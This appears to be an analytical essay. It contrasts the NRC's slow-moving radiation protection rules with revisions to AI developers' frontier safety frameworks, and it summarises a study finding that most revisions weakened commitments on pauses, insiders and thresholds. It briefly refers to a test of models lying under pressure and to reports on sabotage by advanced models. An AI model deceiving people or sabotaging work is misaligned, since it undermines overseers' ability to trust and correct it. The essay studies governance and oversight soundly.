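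The bodies that recommend the linear no-threshold (LNT) model for radiation protection don't claim to have proved it. The Academy's committee found no compelling evidence of a threshold and judged the data consistent with risk rising in proportion to dose. The NCRP concluded in 2018 that nobody was likely to validate LNT at low doses, but that no alternative was more prudent. Two French academies were more skeptical in 2005, doubting that LNT gave valid estimates of cancer risk at low doses, but they considered it useful for judging rules for doses above 1 rem.

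The difficulty is statistical. As the dose falls, researchers need many more people to tell its effect from chance, roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the dose. David Brenner and colleagues, in *Cancer Risks Attributable to Low Doses of Ionizing Radiation* (2003), illustrate this with a study that needs 500 people to measure the effect of 100 rem:

- at 10 rem, 500 × 10² = 50,000 people
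- at 1 rem, 500 × 100² = 5 million people

Researchers would have to follow these people for decades and account for smoking, diet and other causes of cancer. The NRC's medical advisory committee warned that studies large enough to settle the question might be too expensive.

There may therefore never be convincing evidence of a threshold at the doses in dispute, and the NRC can keep its conservative default indefinitely without ignoring any science. The same uncertainty would also make it hard to show that LNT understates the danger.

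### Who paid for safety

For most of this period, American electric utilities were local monopolies whose prices were set by state commissions. The usual formula let a company collect:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × capital invested)

A utility had less reason to fight a stricter rule than a company that competed on price, because it could charge its customers for the equipment. Suppose it installs a $30 million system to treat radioactive gases, with a life of 30 years and an allowed return of 8 percent. In the first year its customers pay $1 million for depreciation and $2.4 million for the return, plus taxes and running costs. The shareholders lose nothing as long as the commission accepts the expense as prudent and the return covers the cost of raising the money. Once the utility had bought the equipment, it also had less to gain from a repeal,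 which would save only the running costs.

Utilities were never guaranteed to recover their costs from customers. In the 1980s, commissions refused to let them pass on billions of dollars in nuclear construction costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and plant owners there had to sell at market prices. Other NRC licensees, such as the firms that use radioactive sources to inspect welds, had always competed for customers. Cost recovery probably made utilities more willing to accept inexpensive rules, but it did not make them seek strict ones, as their lack of interest in Westinghouse's low-release design had shown.

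### Two relaxations that failed

In July 1990 the NRC announced a policy on radiation sources that it considered "below regulatory concern". It planned to exempt some products, practices and wastes from regulation if they exposed individuals to no more than 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem if very many people would be exposed. By the ICRP's present coefficient, 10 millirem adds about 1 chance in 180,000 of cancer. Many people saw the policy as permission to send radioactive waste to ordinary landfills and recycle it into household goods. Environmental groups and state governments protested, and the NRC suspended the policy in 1991. Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, along with a similar statement from 1986. The act also protected the states' right to regulate the disposal of low-level waste if the NRC exempted it, which restored a little of the authority that Minnesota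 had lost in court.

Procedural law had little to do with this failure, because the policy was a statement of how the NRC would decide future exemptions, and Congress ended it without waiting for court review. Exemptions remained difficult for years afterwards. In 1999 the NRC asked for comments on how to handle solid materials with little or no radioactivity, and in March 2005 its staff sent the commissioners a draft rule on releasing them, which the commissioners put aside.

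The next challenge went to the foundations of the rules. In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop basing its limits on LNT. They came from Carol Marcus, a specialist in nuclear medicine, Mark Miller, a health physicist, and a group led by Mohan Doss, a medical physicist. The petitioners relied on hormesis, the hypothesis that low doses of radiation are beneficial because they stimulate the body's defenses. They wanted the NRC to:

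- allow workers up to 10 rem a year if they received it gradually
- raise the public's limit to match the workers', a hundredfold increase
- abolish ALARA
- end the lower limits for pregnant women, embryos and children

The NRC received more than 3,200 comments. Of the 635 unique comments, 535 opposed the petitions. Three federal health and environmental agencies also opposed them. The National Cancer Institute accused the petitioners of choosing studies selectively and citing old analyses that later data on the same people did not support. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health cited a 2015 study of more than 308,000 nuclear workers in the United States, Britain and France, in which those with higher accumulated doses were more likely to die of leukemia. The NRC's medical advisers acknowledged growing doubts about LNT in the literature, but recommended keeping it "for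 the time being".

In a 2019 paper, NRC staff proposed denying the petitions, and the commissioners acted on it in July 2021, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2021). Siegel, Sacks and Greenspan, longtime opponents of LNT, noted in a commentary that the petitions were by then six years old.

The NRC put the burden of proof on the petitioners and found that they had not met it. No major advisory body had found compelling evidence of a threshold, and none supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. The petitioners argued that the NRC had a conflict of interest because it helped pay for the Academy's and the NCRP's work. The NRC answered that it had not influenced the findings and that the petitioners had not shown any of them to be unsound.

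The petitioners also called the cost of the rules enormous. The NRC replied that they had offered no new figures, but its stronger argument was legal. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency may not consider cost when deciding what that requires. The NRC classed its LNT-based rules as necessary for adequate protection, so expense alone could not justify repealing them.

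The petitions asked for an extreme change. A regulator could doubt LNT at very low doses and still refuse to let a child receive 10 rem a year. The petitions' failure shows how much evidence the NRC wanted before it would abandon LNT altogether. It is weaker evidence of how the NRC would have treated a modest request, such as exempting doses below some small level from ALARA.

### Refusals to tighten

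Radiation rules for workers did not keep tightening after 1991, which suggests that procedure and expert advice could impede tightening as well as relaxation. The NRC left the ICRP's 1990 recommendation, an average of 2 rem a year, out of the rule it issued in May 1991.

The NRC has explained this omission in different ways. In *Recommendations for Policy and Technical Direction to Revise Radiation Protection Regulations* (2012), its staff wrote that the agency could not have considered the lower limit because it fell outside the range of options on which the public had commented. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC attributes the decision to its regulatory experience. Both explanations can be true, but the timing supports the staff's. The ICRP had recommended 100 millirem as the main limit for the public in 1985, early enough for the NRC to include it in the same rule. Public comment can protect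 a strict rule from sudden repeal, but in this case it may have kept the NRC from adopting a stricter limit.

That explains 1991 but not the two decades that followed, when the NRC could have made a new proposal. In 2002 the commissioners agreed to wait until the ICRP finished revising its recommendations, which took until 2007. The staff then consulted licensees, states and the public, and in April 2012 it asked the commissioners to let it explore a worker limit of 2 rem a year.

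The NRC staff's main argument was that estimates of the risk had risen. Most of the 1991 rule assumed a risk of 1.25 in 10,000 per rem, counting fatal cancer and inherited disease. The ICRP had since adopted about 5 in 10,000. The difference matters most for people who receive high doses throughout their careers:

| Dose each year for 40 years | Total dose | Added risk, older estimate | Added risk, newer estimate |
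|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rem | 40 rem | 0.5 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 rem | 80 rem | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 5 rem | 200 rem | 2.5 percent | 10 percent |

The ICRP wanted to keep a worker's lifetime total below 100 rem, which someone receiving 5 rem a year reaches in 20 years. The staff found that the vast majority of workers already received less than the ICRP's recommended limit, and credited ALARA for this rather than the legal limit. But a small number approached 5 rem every year.

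Most of the licensees and other groups that the staff consulted opposed any change. They predicted that a lower limit would disrupt medical care and industrial work and cause more violations. The staff asked for details but received little further information. State regulators generally supported a change.

In December 2012, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2012) told the staff not to develop the case for a lower limit. The memorandum gives no reason. Apostolakis, one of the five commissioners, took no position in his *Notation Vote* because he thought the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards should have advised on so important a question first. The commissioners let the staff work on updating the methods and vocabulary for calculating doses, and told it to improve guidance on ALARA.

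When the NRC asked for comments on this smaller project in 2014, it received more than 90 individual letters and almost 3,000 form letters. Most opposed a revision, usually because their writers considered the existing rules safe enough and the changes expensive. The NRC abandoned even this project in 2016, along with a parallel update of Appendix I, during an agency-wide effort to reduce its workload. As a result, parts of its rules still relied on scientific recommendations from 1958.

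### The backfit rule

The NRC's rules make it harder to impose new requirements, called backfits, on reactors already approved for construction or operation. Before imposing a backfit, the agency normally has to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements, ensure adequate protection, or redefine what adequate protection means. Similar provisions cover some other nuclear facilities.

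In 1991 the NRC concluded that its revised rule passed the cost test. It said it would have issued the rule anyway, because the changes redefined adequate protection and were therefore exempt from the test. In 2012 NRC staff warned that many of their new recommendations would not qualify for that exemption, so the agency would have to justify the cost.

A lower worker limit did badly on this test because few people would benefit. Suppose 500 workers each receive 3 rem a year and a new limit reduces that to 2 rem. The limit would prevent 500 person-rem a year, worth $1 million at the $2,000 per person-rem that the NRC then used. A national program of new procedures, equipment and staff could easily cost more. NRC staff (2012) told the reactor safeguards committee that by traditional analysis there was "little justification for changes", although some individuals could exceed the recommended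 lifetime dose.

The law treats cost differently depending on whether a change would loosen or tighten the existing limit. The NRC considers the current 5 rem limit part of adequate protection, so a licensee cannot have it raised merely by showing that compliance is expensive. But expense can be enough to defeat a 2 rem limit, because the agency does not consider that limit necessary for adequate protection. The backfit rule generally leaves the NRC free to relax a requirement, so in this respect the agency's procedures favor looser rules.

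### Procedure and pressure

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. He argues that policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

Suppose two bodies must agree to change a limit of 5 rem, and each prefers whatever limit is closest to its ideal. If the first wants 2 rem and the second wants 8, any change makes one of them worse off, so the limit stays at 5. If the second body comes to want 4 rem, both prefer any limit between 3 and 5 to the existing one, and the rule can tighten. If the first body had instead come to want 7 rem, the rule could have loosened.

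This theory fits the NRC imperfectly. A majority of its commissioners must agree to a new rule. Congress can overturn the rule but does not have to approve it, and a court can reject the agency's reasons without choosing the policy. The ICRP has no veto. Even so, the theory fits the period from 1991 to 2021 fairly well, because proposals to change the main worker limit in either direction failed.

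Neither the theory nor procedural law predicts whether a rule will tighten or loosen when it changes. The Administrative Procedure Act already applied in 1955, when AEC commissioner Willard Libby, quoted by Walker and Wellock, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The act was the same in 1970, when the commissioners, under growing public criticism, reversed their position on numerical design objectives. The 1992 revocation also followed public protest, and it stopped a relaxation that the NRC wanted.

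Expert advice can evidently change a radiation rule in either direction if nobody with influence objects strongly. In 1991 the NRC cut the public's limit to a fifth of its former level, mainly because the ICRP had recommended it. There was nothing like the Minnesota campaign behind that change. In 2002 the NRC relaxed the skin-dose rule on technical grounds, with little public attention. Both changes count against the idea that procedure makes a rule hard to move and political pressure decides the direction. In 2012, experts favored a lower worker limit, but licensees resisted and no public campaign like Minnesota's took the workers' side.

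A clearer counterexample would be a decision to lower the worker limit over licensees' objections and without a public campaign, or to raise the public's limit despite widespread protest. Neither happened between 1991 and 2021. This is weaker support than it seems, because one can nearly always find some political pressure after a decision and credit it with the outcome. A fair test has to identify the pressure before the decision and compare it with the experts' advice. The 2026 proposal to remove ALARA comes close, since it followed a presidential order while the main advisory bodies still recommended LNT.

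## What did AI developers change in their thresholds and safeguards?

Anthropic can revise its safety framework far more easily than the NRC can revise a rule. Anthropic's chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. The company does not have to invite public comments first. It published nine versions of the framework between September 2023 and July 2026.

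Other developers have revised their frameworks less often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers. xAI had published five versions and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver had published two each. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had published only one each. Any trend in revisions therefore covers only seven of the twelve companies.

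### Anthropic's pause commitment

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the revisions so far.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer intervals between tests, less specific safeguards, a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance; a new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
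| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A rewrite that separated company plans from industry recommendations and dropped the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold, and a statement that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
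| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A revised AI research threshold, fewer staff entitled to unredacted risk reports, a duty to disclose redactions |

In 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter requirements than the one below. It committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for a level.

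Version 2.0 replaced this general rule with a series of steps. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer could first approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler than the missing safeguards but gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable as the one that needed the stronger security.

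Zhu counts the move from version 1.0 to 2.0 as a weakening of the pause commitment. Anthropic's changelog described the same revision as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions have some basis, because version 2.0 kept the principle and the possibility of a pause in training but let the company try several other measures before the strongest restrictions.

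Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promises to pause and to delete weights, along with the rule about training. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, mainly when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of them. In other cases, it says it "would strongly consider" pausing.

How much this changed in practice is debatable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They are less worried than some other critics because they already doubted that the company would pause, and because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor did not match them. They also note that many readers had thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

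Anthropic also dropped, in stages, a less conspicuous promise to define the tests and safeguards for more dangerous models in advance. The original policy required the company to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, so the ASL-4 tests had to exist by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 replaced this duty with a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. In version 3.4, the company calls specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make. Outsiders can therefore no longer find out beforehand which controls a more dangerous model would require.

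### Insiders, and the split of 2026

Version 2.2, released in May 2025, changed a safeguard but not the capability thresholds. The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights, and the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider and every state-compromised insider. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

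If an engineer with such access copied the weights and sold them to a criminal group, the earlier exclusion would not have covered the theft, because no state was involved. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could meet its standard without being able to prevent such a theft. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called the change a minor revision to a footnote. It reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come through its public products.

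The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy went further by separating plans that the company will carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone.

| Danger | Anthropic's requirement in 2.2 | Company plan in 3.4 | Industry recommendation in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make a chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that misuse and theft will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
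| Helping expert teams to develop new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security at about RAND Security Level 4 |
| Doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | No threshold | No threshold |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, published reports with outside review | Security at about RAND Security Level 4, and protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

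Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt RAND Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND, and protect against insiders with the highest level of access. RAND Security Level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights, as was the old ASL-4 security standard.

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund stress, not the safeguards it already had in place. The promises had always been incomplete because the company never fully defined ASL-4, so it is hard to say exactly how much protection they would have given.

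The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some used only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, its board and the trust must approve the report. It must also keep a public roadmap of safety goals, though it does not treat them as firm commitments. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

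### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In the beta, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Version 2 has only a clause on third-party evaluation, which OpenAI can use at its discretion. Under a new footnote, versions that OpenAI compresses, fine-tunes or distills from a model below its "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog includes the new competitor clause but omits both of these changes. OpenAI had not replaced version 2 when Zhu collected the documents, but in May 2026 it added a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

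Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. One of its thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed it if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, but the new wording, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", dropped both the 2x example and the 2020-2024 baseline.

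Zhu codes this as a weakening, which is debatable. Under the study's own rules, a change to an illustrative example counts only if it alters the rule, and "2x" was only an example. Without it, DeepMind could decide that a 50 percent speed-up was substantial, or that a threefold one was not. This makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, but not necessarily higher. Another edit to the same sentence is clearer evidence of loosening. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one, taken literally, covers only a model that has been used that way.

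Other changes in version 3.0 gave DeepMind more discretion. The company had previously written that it "will" update a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to deploy, through adversarial testing. Under version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The new version also refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming the three councils that could make decisions under version 2.0.

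xAI published two drafts of its Risk Management Framework ten days apart in February 2025, then new versions in August and December 2025 and June 2026. It gave no account of what it had changed in any of them. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with weaker language about who would do the testing. The December 2025 version set a numerical condition for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. That was a lenient condition, since a model could lie 49 percent of the time and pass. But an outsider could check it. The June 2026 version replaced it with a general criterion for acceptable risk that has no number.

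Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025. In March it posted a changed file under the same version number. The new file dropped the words "match or" from the description of the models covered, so the framework no longer applied to models that equaled the existing frontier without exceeding it.

Version 2, in April 2026, was much longer. It also changed Meta's response to a model at its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is looser, but less so than the labels suggest. Under the old version, Meta would also have worked to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new one, it must have strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to that level and can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu codes the change as mixed.

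### Twelve revisions counted

A reader could pick clauses from these documents to support almost any account of how they changed. Zhu tried to avoid this by tracing every commitment through twelve revisions by the seven companies. A commitment was any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu matched each commitment to its counterpart in the next version, then looked for commitments with no predecessor, which gave 710 entries.

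A change counted as material if it altered at least one of these:

- the scope of the commitment
- its threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a result

Zhu classified each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" meant that the commitment survived only in a companion document or among recommendations that do not bind the company. Rewording a commitment without altering its force did not count as a change, but dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" did, because such a list defines what the rule covers.

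The earlier versions contained 536 commitments. The companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (43 percent), strengthened 76 (14 percent) and left the other 230 materially unchanged. Zhu's headline figure covers only the 306 that changed:

230 ÷ 306 = 75 percent

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share, additions excluded | Weakening share, additions included |
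|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% | 53% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
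| xAI, second draft, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |
| All twelve | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

The table has one more strengthening than Zhu's text, in DeepMind's version 3.0, which makes no difference to the overall percentages.

### How firm is the 75 percent?

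Weakenings were not the majority in DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 or xAI's December 2025 revision, which changed only four existing commitments. The overall result does not depend on any single company, since the share of weakenings stays between 67 and 78 percent when each company is left out in turn.

The result depends much more on how new commitments are counted. Zhu's headline figure excludes the 173 additions. If each one counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to 230 of 480 changes, or 48 percent, and they are the majority in only six of the twelve revisions. But a third of the additions come from Meta's version 2. Without Meta, weakenings make up 219 of 399 changes, or 55 percent.

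Both ways of counting have flaws. A count that includes additions can include promises worded as weakly as "may", and a new duty to publish a report does not make up for a lost duty to pause. That count also overstates Naver's additions, because the company's 2024 framework is public only as a short English summary. But a count that ignores additions misses Anthropic's risk reports and most of what Meta did in 2026. Taken together, the figures show that developers mostly weakened the promises they had already made, and added about three new ones for every four they weakened.

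The coding of mixed changes is a smaller problem. When a company strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted the change as a weakening. If these 54 changes are excluded, 70 percent of the remainder are weakenings. If all 54 are counted as strengthenings, the share is 177 of 306, or 58 percent.

The coding has had little independent checking. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first pass under rules Zhu wrote. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Further Claude models repeated the work and agreed closely with the final codes on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. In a sample of 50 entries, two of these models put the weakening share at 77 and 78 percent, compared with 85 percent under Zhu's codes. No human other than Zhu coded the documents, so the agreement shows that similar models apply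 the rules consistently, but a person with different expectations might read the clauses differently.

The count also omits seven revisions, including those in which Anthropic dropped its duty to define tests in advance and excluded more insiders from its security standard. Most of the omitted revisions were small. Zhu separately traced one, Anthropic's version 3.1, and found that 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new.

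All these percentages weight every commitment equally, so a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts as much as a promise to hold a meeting.

### What the companies told their readers

Zhu mainly asked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. Microsoft, for instance, used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog has the entry "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled.

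The companies failed to identify 64 percent of material changes under Zhu's strict standard, which counts a partial announcement like this as no announcement, and 30 percent under the lenient standard, which counts it as an announcement. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no accounts of its changes.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was giving up commitments that it would have had to keep alone. Yet by the strict standard, it left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of further capabilities to investigate, on which cyberattacks had been the only entry. The company published redlines, copies of the document with every edit marked, for five smaller revisions but not for this rewrite.

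By the strict standard, companies left 70 percent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, which weakens the evidence of selective reporting. The companies were about as likely to say nothing about a weakening as about a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

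Much of the gap also comes from DeepMind. In its two revisions, DeepMind clearly identified none of 23 weakenings but 11 of 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, the figures are 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions Zhu could test, but OpenAI's had only two strengthenings and three others had four each. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may favor the new measures they are introducing, and does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

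In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two developers revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers concluded that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification". They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a changelog that gives reasons. Their finding supports Zhu's, but the two are not wholly independent because Zhu used some of their examples to calibrate the coding.

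The scores in Stelling and colleagues also show that the companies' safety frameworks contained little to weaken. Anthropic's framework ranked first with 34 percent, Cohere's came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" to leave decisions, such as whether to pause, to their own judgment.

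### Which part loosened most?

Zhu counts 69 material changes to thresholds and triggers and 60 to the consequences of a test result, but does not give the direction of change for each category. Determining which part of the frameworks loosened most therefore requires reading the clauses themselves.

Numerical thresholds were rare to begin with, and companies tended to delete or redefine them instead of raising them. Anthropic's highest AI research threshold shows how hard the direction can be to judge. In version 2.2 the company estimated how fast effective compute had grown between 2018 and 2024:

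4.2 (computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35 times a year

A model would cross the earlier threshold if it led to two years of 35-fold growth in one year, or about 1,000-fold growth. Version 3.4 has no fixed figure. Its threshold is AI progress twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. In the company's illustration, normal growth is 9-fold a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. That is far below 1,000-fold, so the new definition could be stricter.

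But the new test also requires that automation plausibly explain most of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to produce still faster progress. Anthropic specifies that a model does not meet this test if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors keep overall progress steady or slow it down. A model can also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

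The triggers for testing loosened more clearly. The first version of Anthropic's policy required full testing every three months and a sixfold margin for further scaling. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the margin. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In 2026 it replaced that schedule with assessments tied to a product's launch and use.

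Anthropic also removed its lower AI research threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. The policy then in force required Anthropic to show that a model was below the threshold. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without that threshold. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most advanced models, which covered part of what crossing the threshold would have required.

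Anthropic has also dropped the burden of proof. In version 3.4, a model meets the AI research threshold if Anthropic determines that it does. The company still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but only as a standard for the industry. The NRC, by contrast, has kept LNT through every revision of its rules.

Developers weakened their safeguards less than their thresholds, at least the safeguards already in use. The main exception was in 2025, when Anthropic excluded insiders and so narrowed a safeguard it was about to need for its more capable models.

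Developers most clearly loosened their commitments about what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic no longer promises to stop training or delete a model's weights when its safeguards fall short, and Meta can now release models it had said it would withhold. Better measurement may explain some changes to thresholds, but not dropping a promise to stop, because a company can keep that promise however it measures the danger.

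## Why did the AI commitments loosen?

Anthropic gave two main reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. It argued that if one company held back alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and that its original thresholds had proved hard to apply. Critics add that nobody outside the company could have stopped the change. Competition, learning and the lack of an outside veto each account for part of the loosening across the industry. They are hard to separate, because a company has more reason to find fault with a promise that is a burden to keep.

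### What the competitor clauses allow

Anthropic's first competitor clause, in 2023, applied only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. The 2024 version had a much lower threshold, and OpenAI added its own competitor clause in Section 4.3 of its 2025 Preparedness Framework.

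| Clause | Trigger | What the company may or must do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | May lower its required safeguards | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk, including its own, and presses the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, Section 4.3 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards for that kind of danger | The change adds no meaningful risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival |
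| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Must match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does | Anthropic judges by its best efforts |
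| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

Google DeepMind has a looser provision. Version 2.0 of its framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it set no trigger or procedure.

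OpenAI has committed to keeping its safeguards stronger than its rival's, so the least careful developer determines how far they can fall. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI could drop much of its own and still be the more careful of the two. It would also have to show that doing so added no meaningful risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

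Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises more only if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful too. The two promises to delay cover opposite extremes, so neither applies if Anthropic has three close competitors and one of them is careless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi points out that the new policy also lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, whereas the old clause let it follow a rival across.

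Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in. Developers know little about one another's unreleased models and even less about their security.

### Two firms and a penalty

A simple game shows why companies that would all prefer strict safeguards might still abandon them. Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safeguard or relax it. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a firm values, including revenue, influence and reputation.

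| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 6 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| A relaxes | A gets 8, B gets 2 | 4 each |

If B holds, A gets 8 by relaxing and 6 by holding. If B relaxes, A gets 4 by relaxing and 2 by holding. Relaxing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both relax and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held.

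Now suppose that a regulator fines any firm that relaxes, at a cost of 3:

- relaxing while the other firm holds: 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 6
- relaxing while the other firm relaxes: 4 − 3 = 1, which is less than 2

Holding is now better whatever the other firm does, so both firms hold and get 6. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, as long as both firms face it. If only A faces it, A holds and gets 2 while B relaxes and gets 8. A company that makes a strict promise on its own is in A's position, because breaking the promise would hurt its reputation, while its rivals face no such penalty. This is the core of Anthropic's complaint about its old policy.

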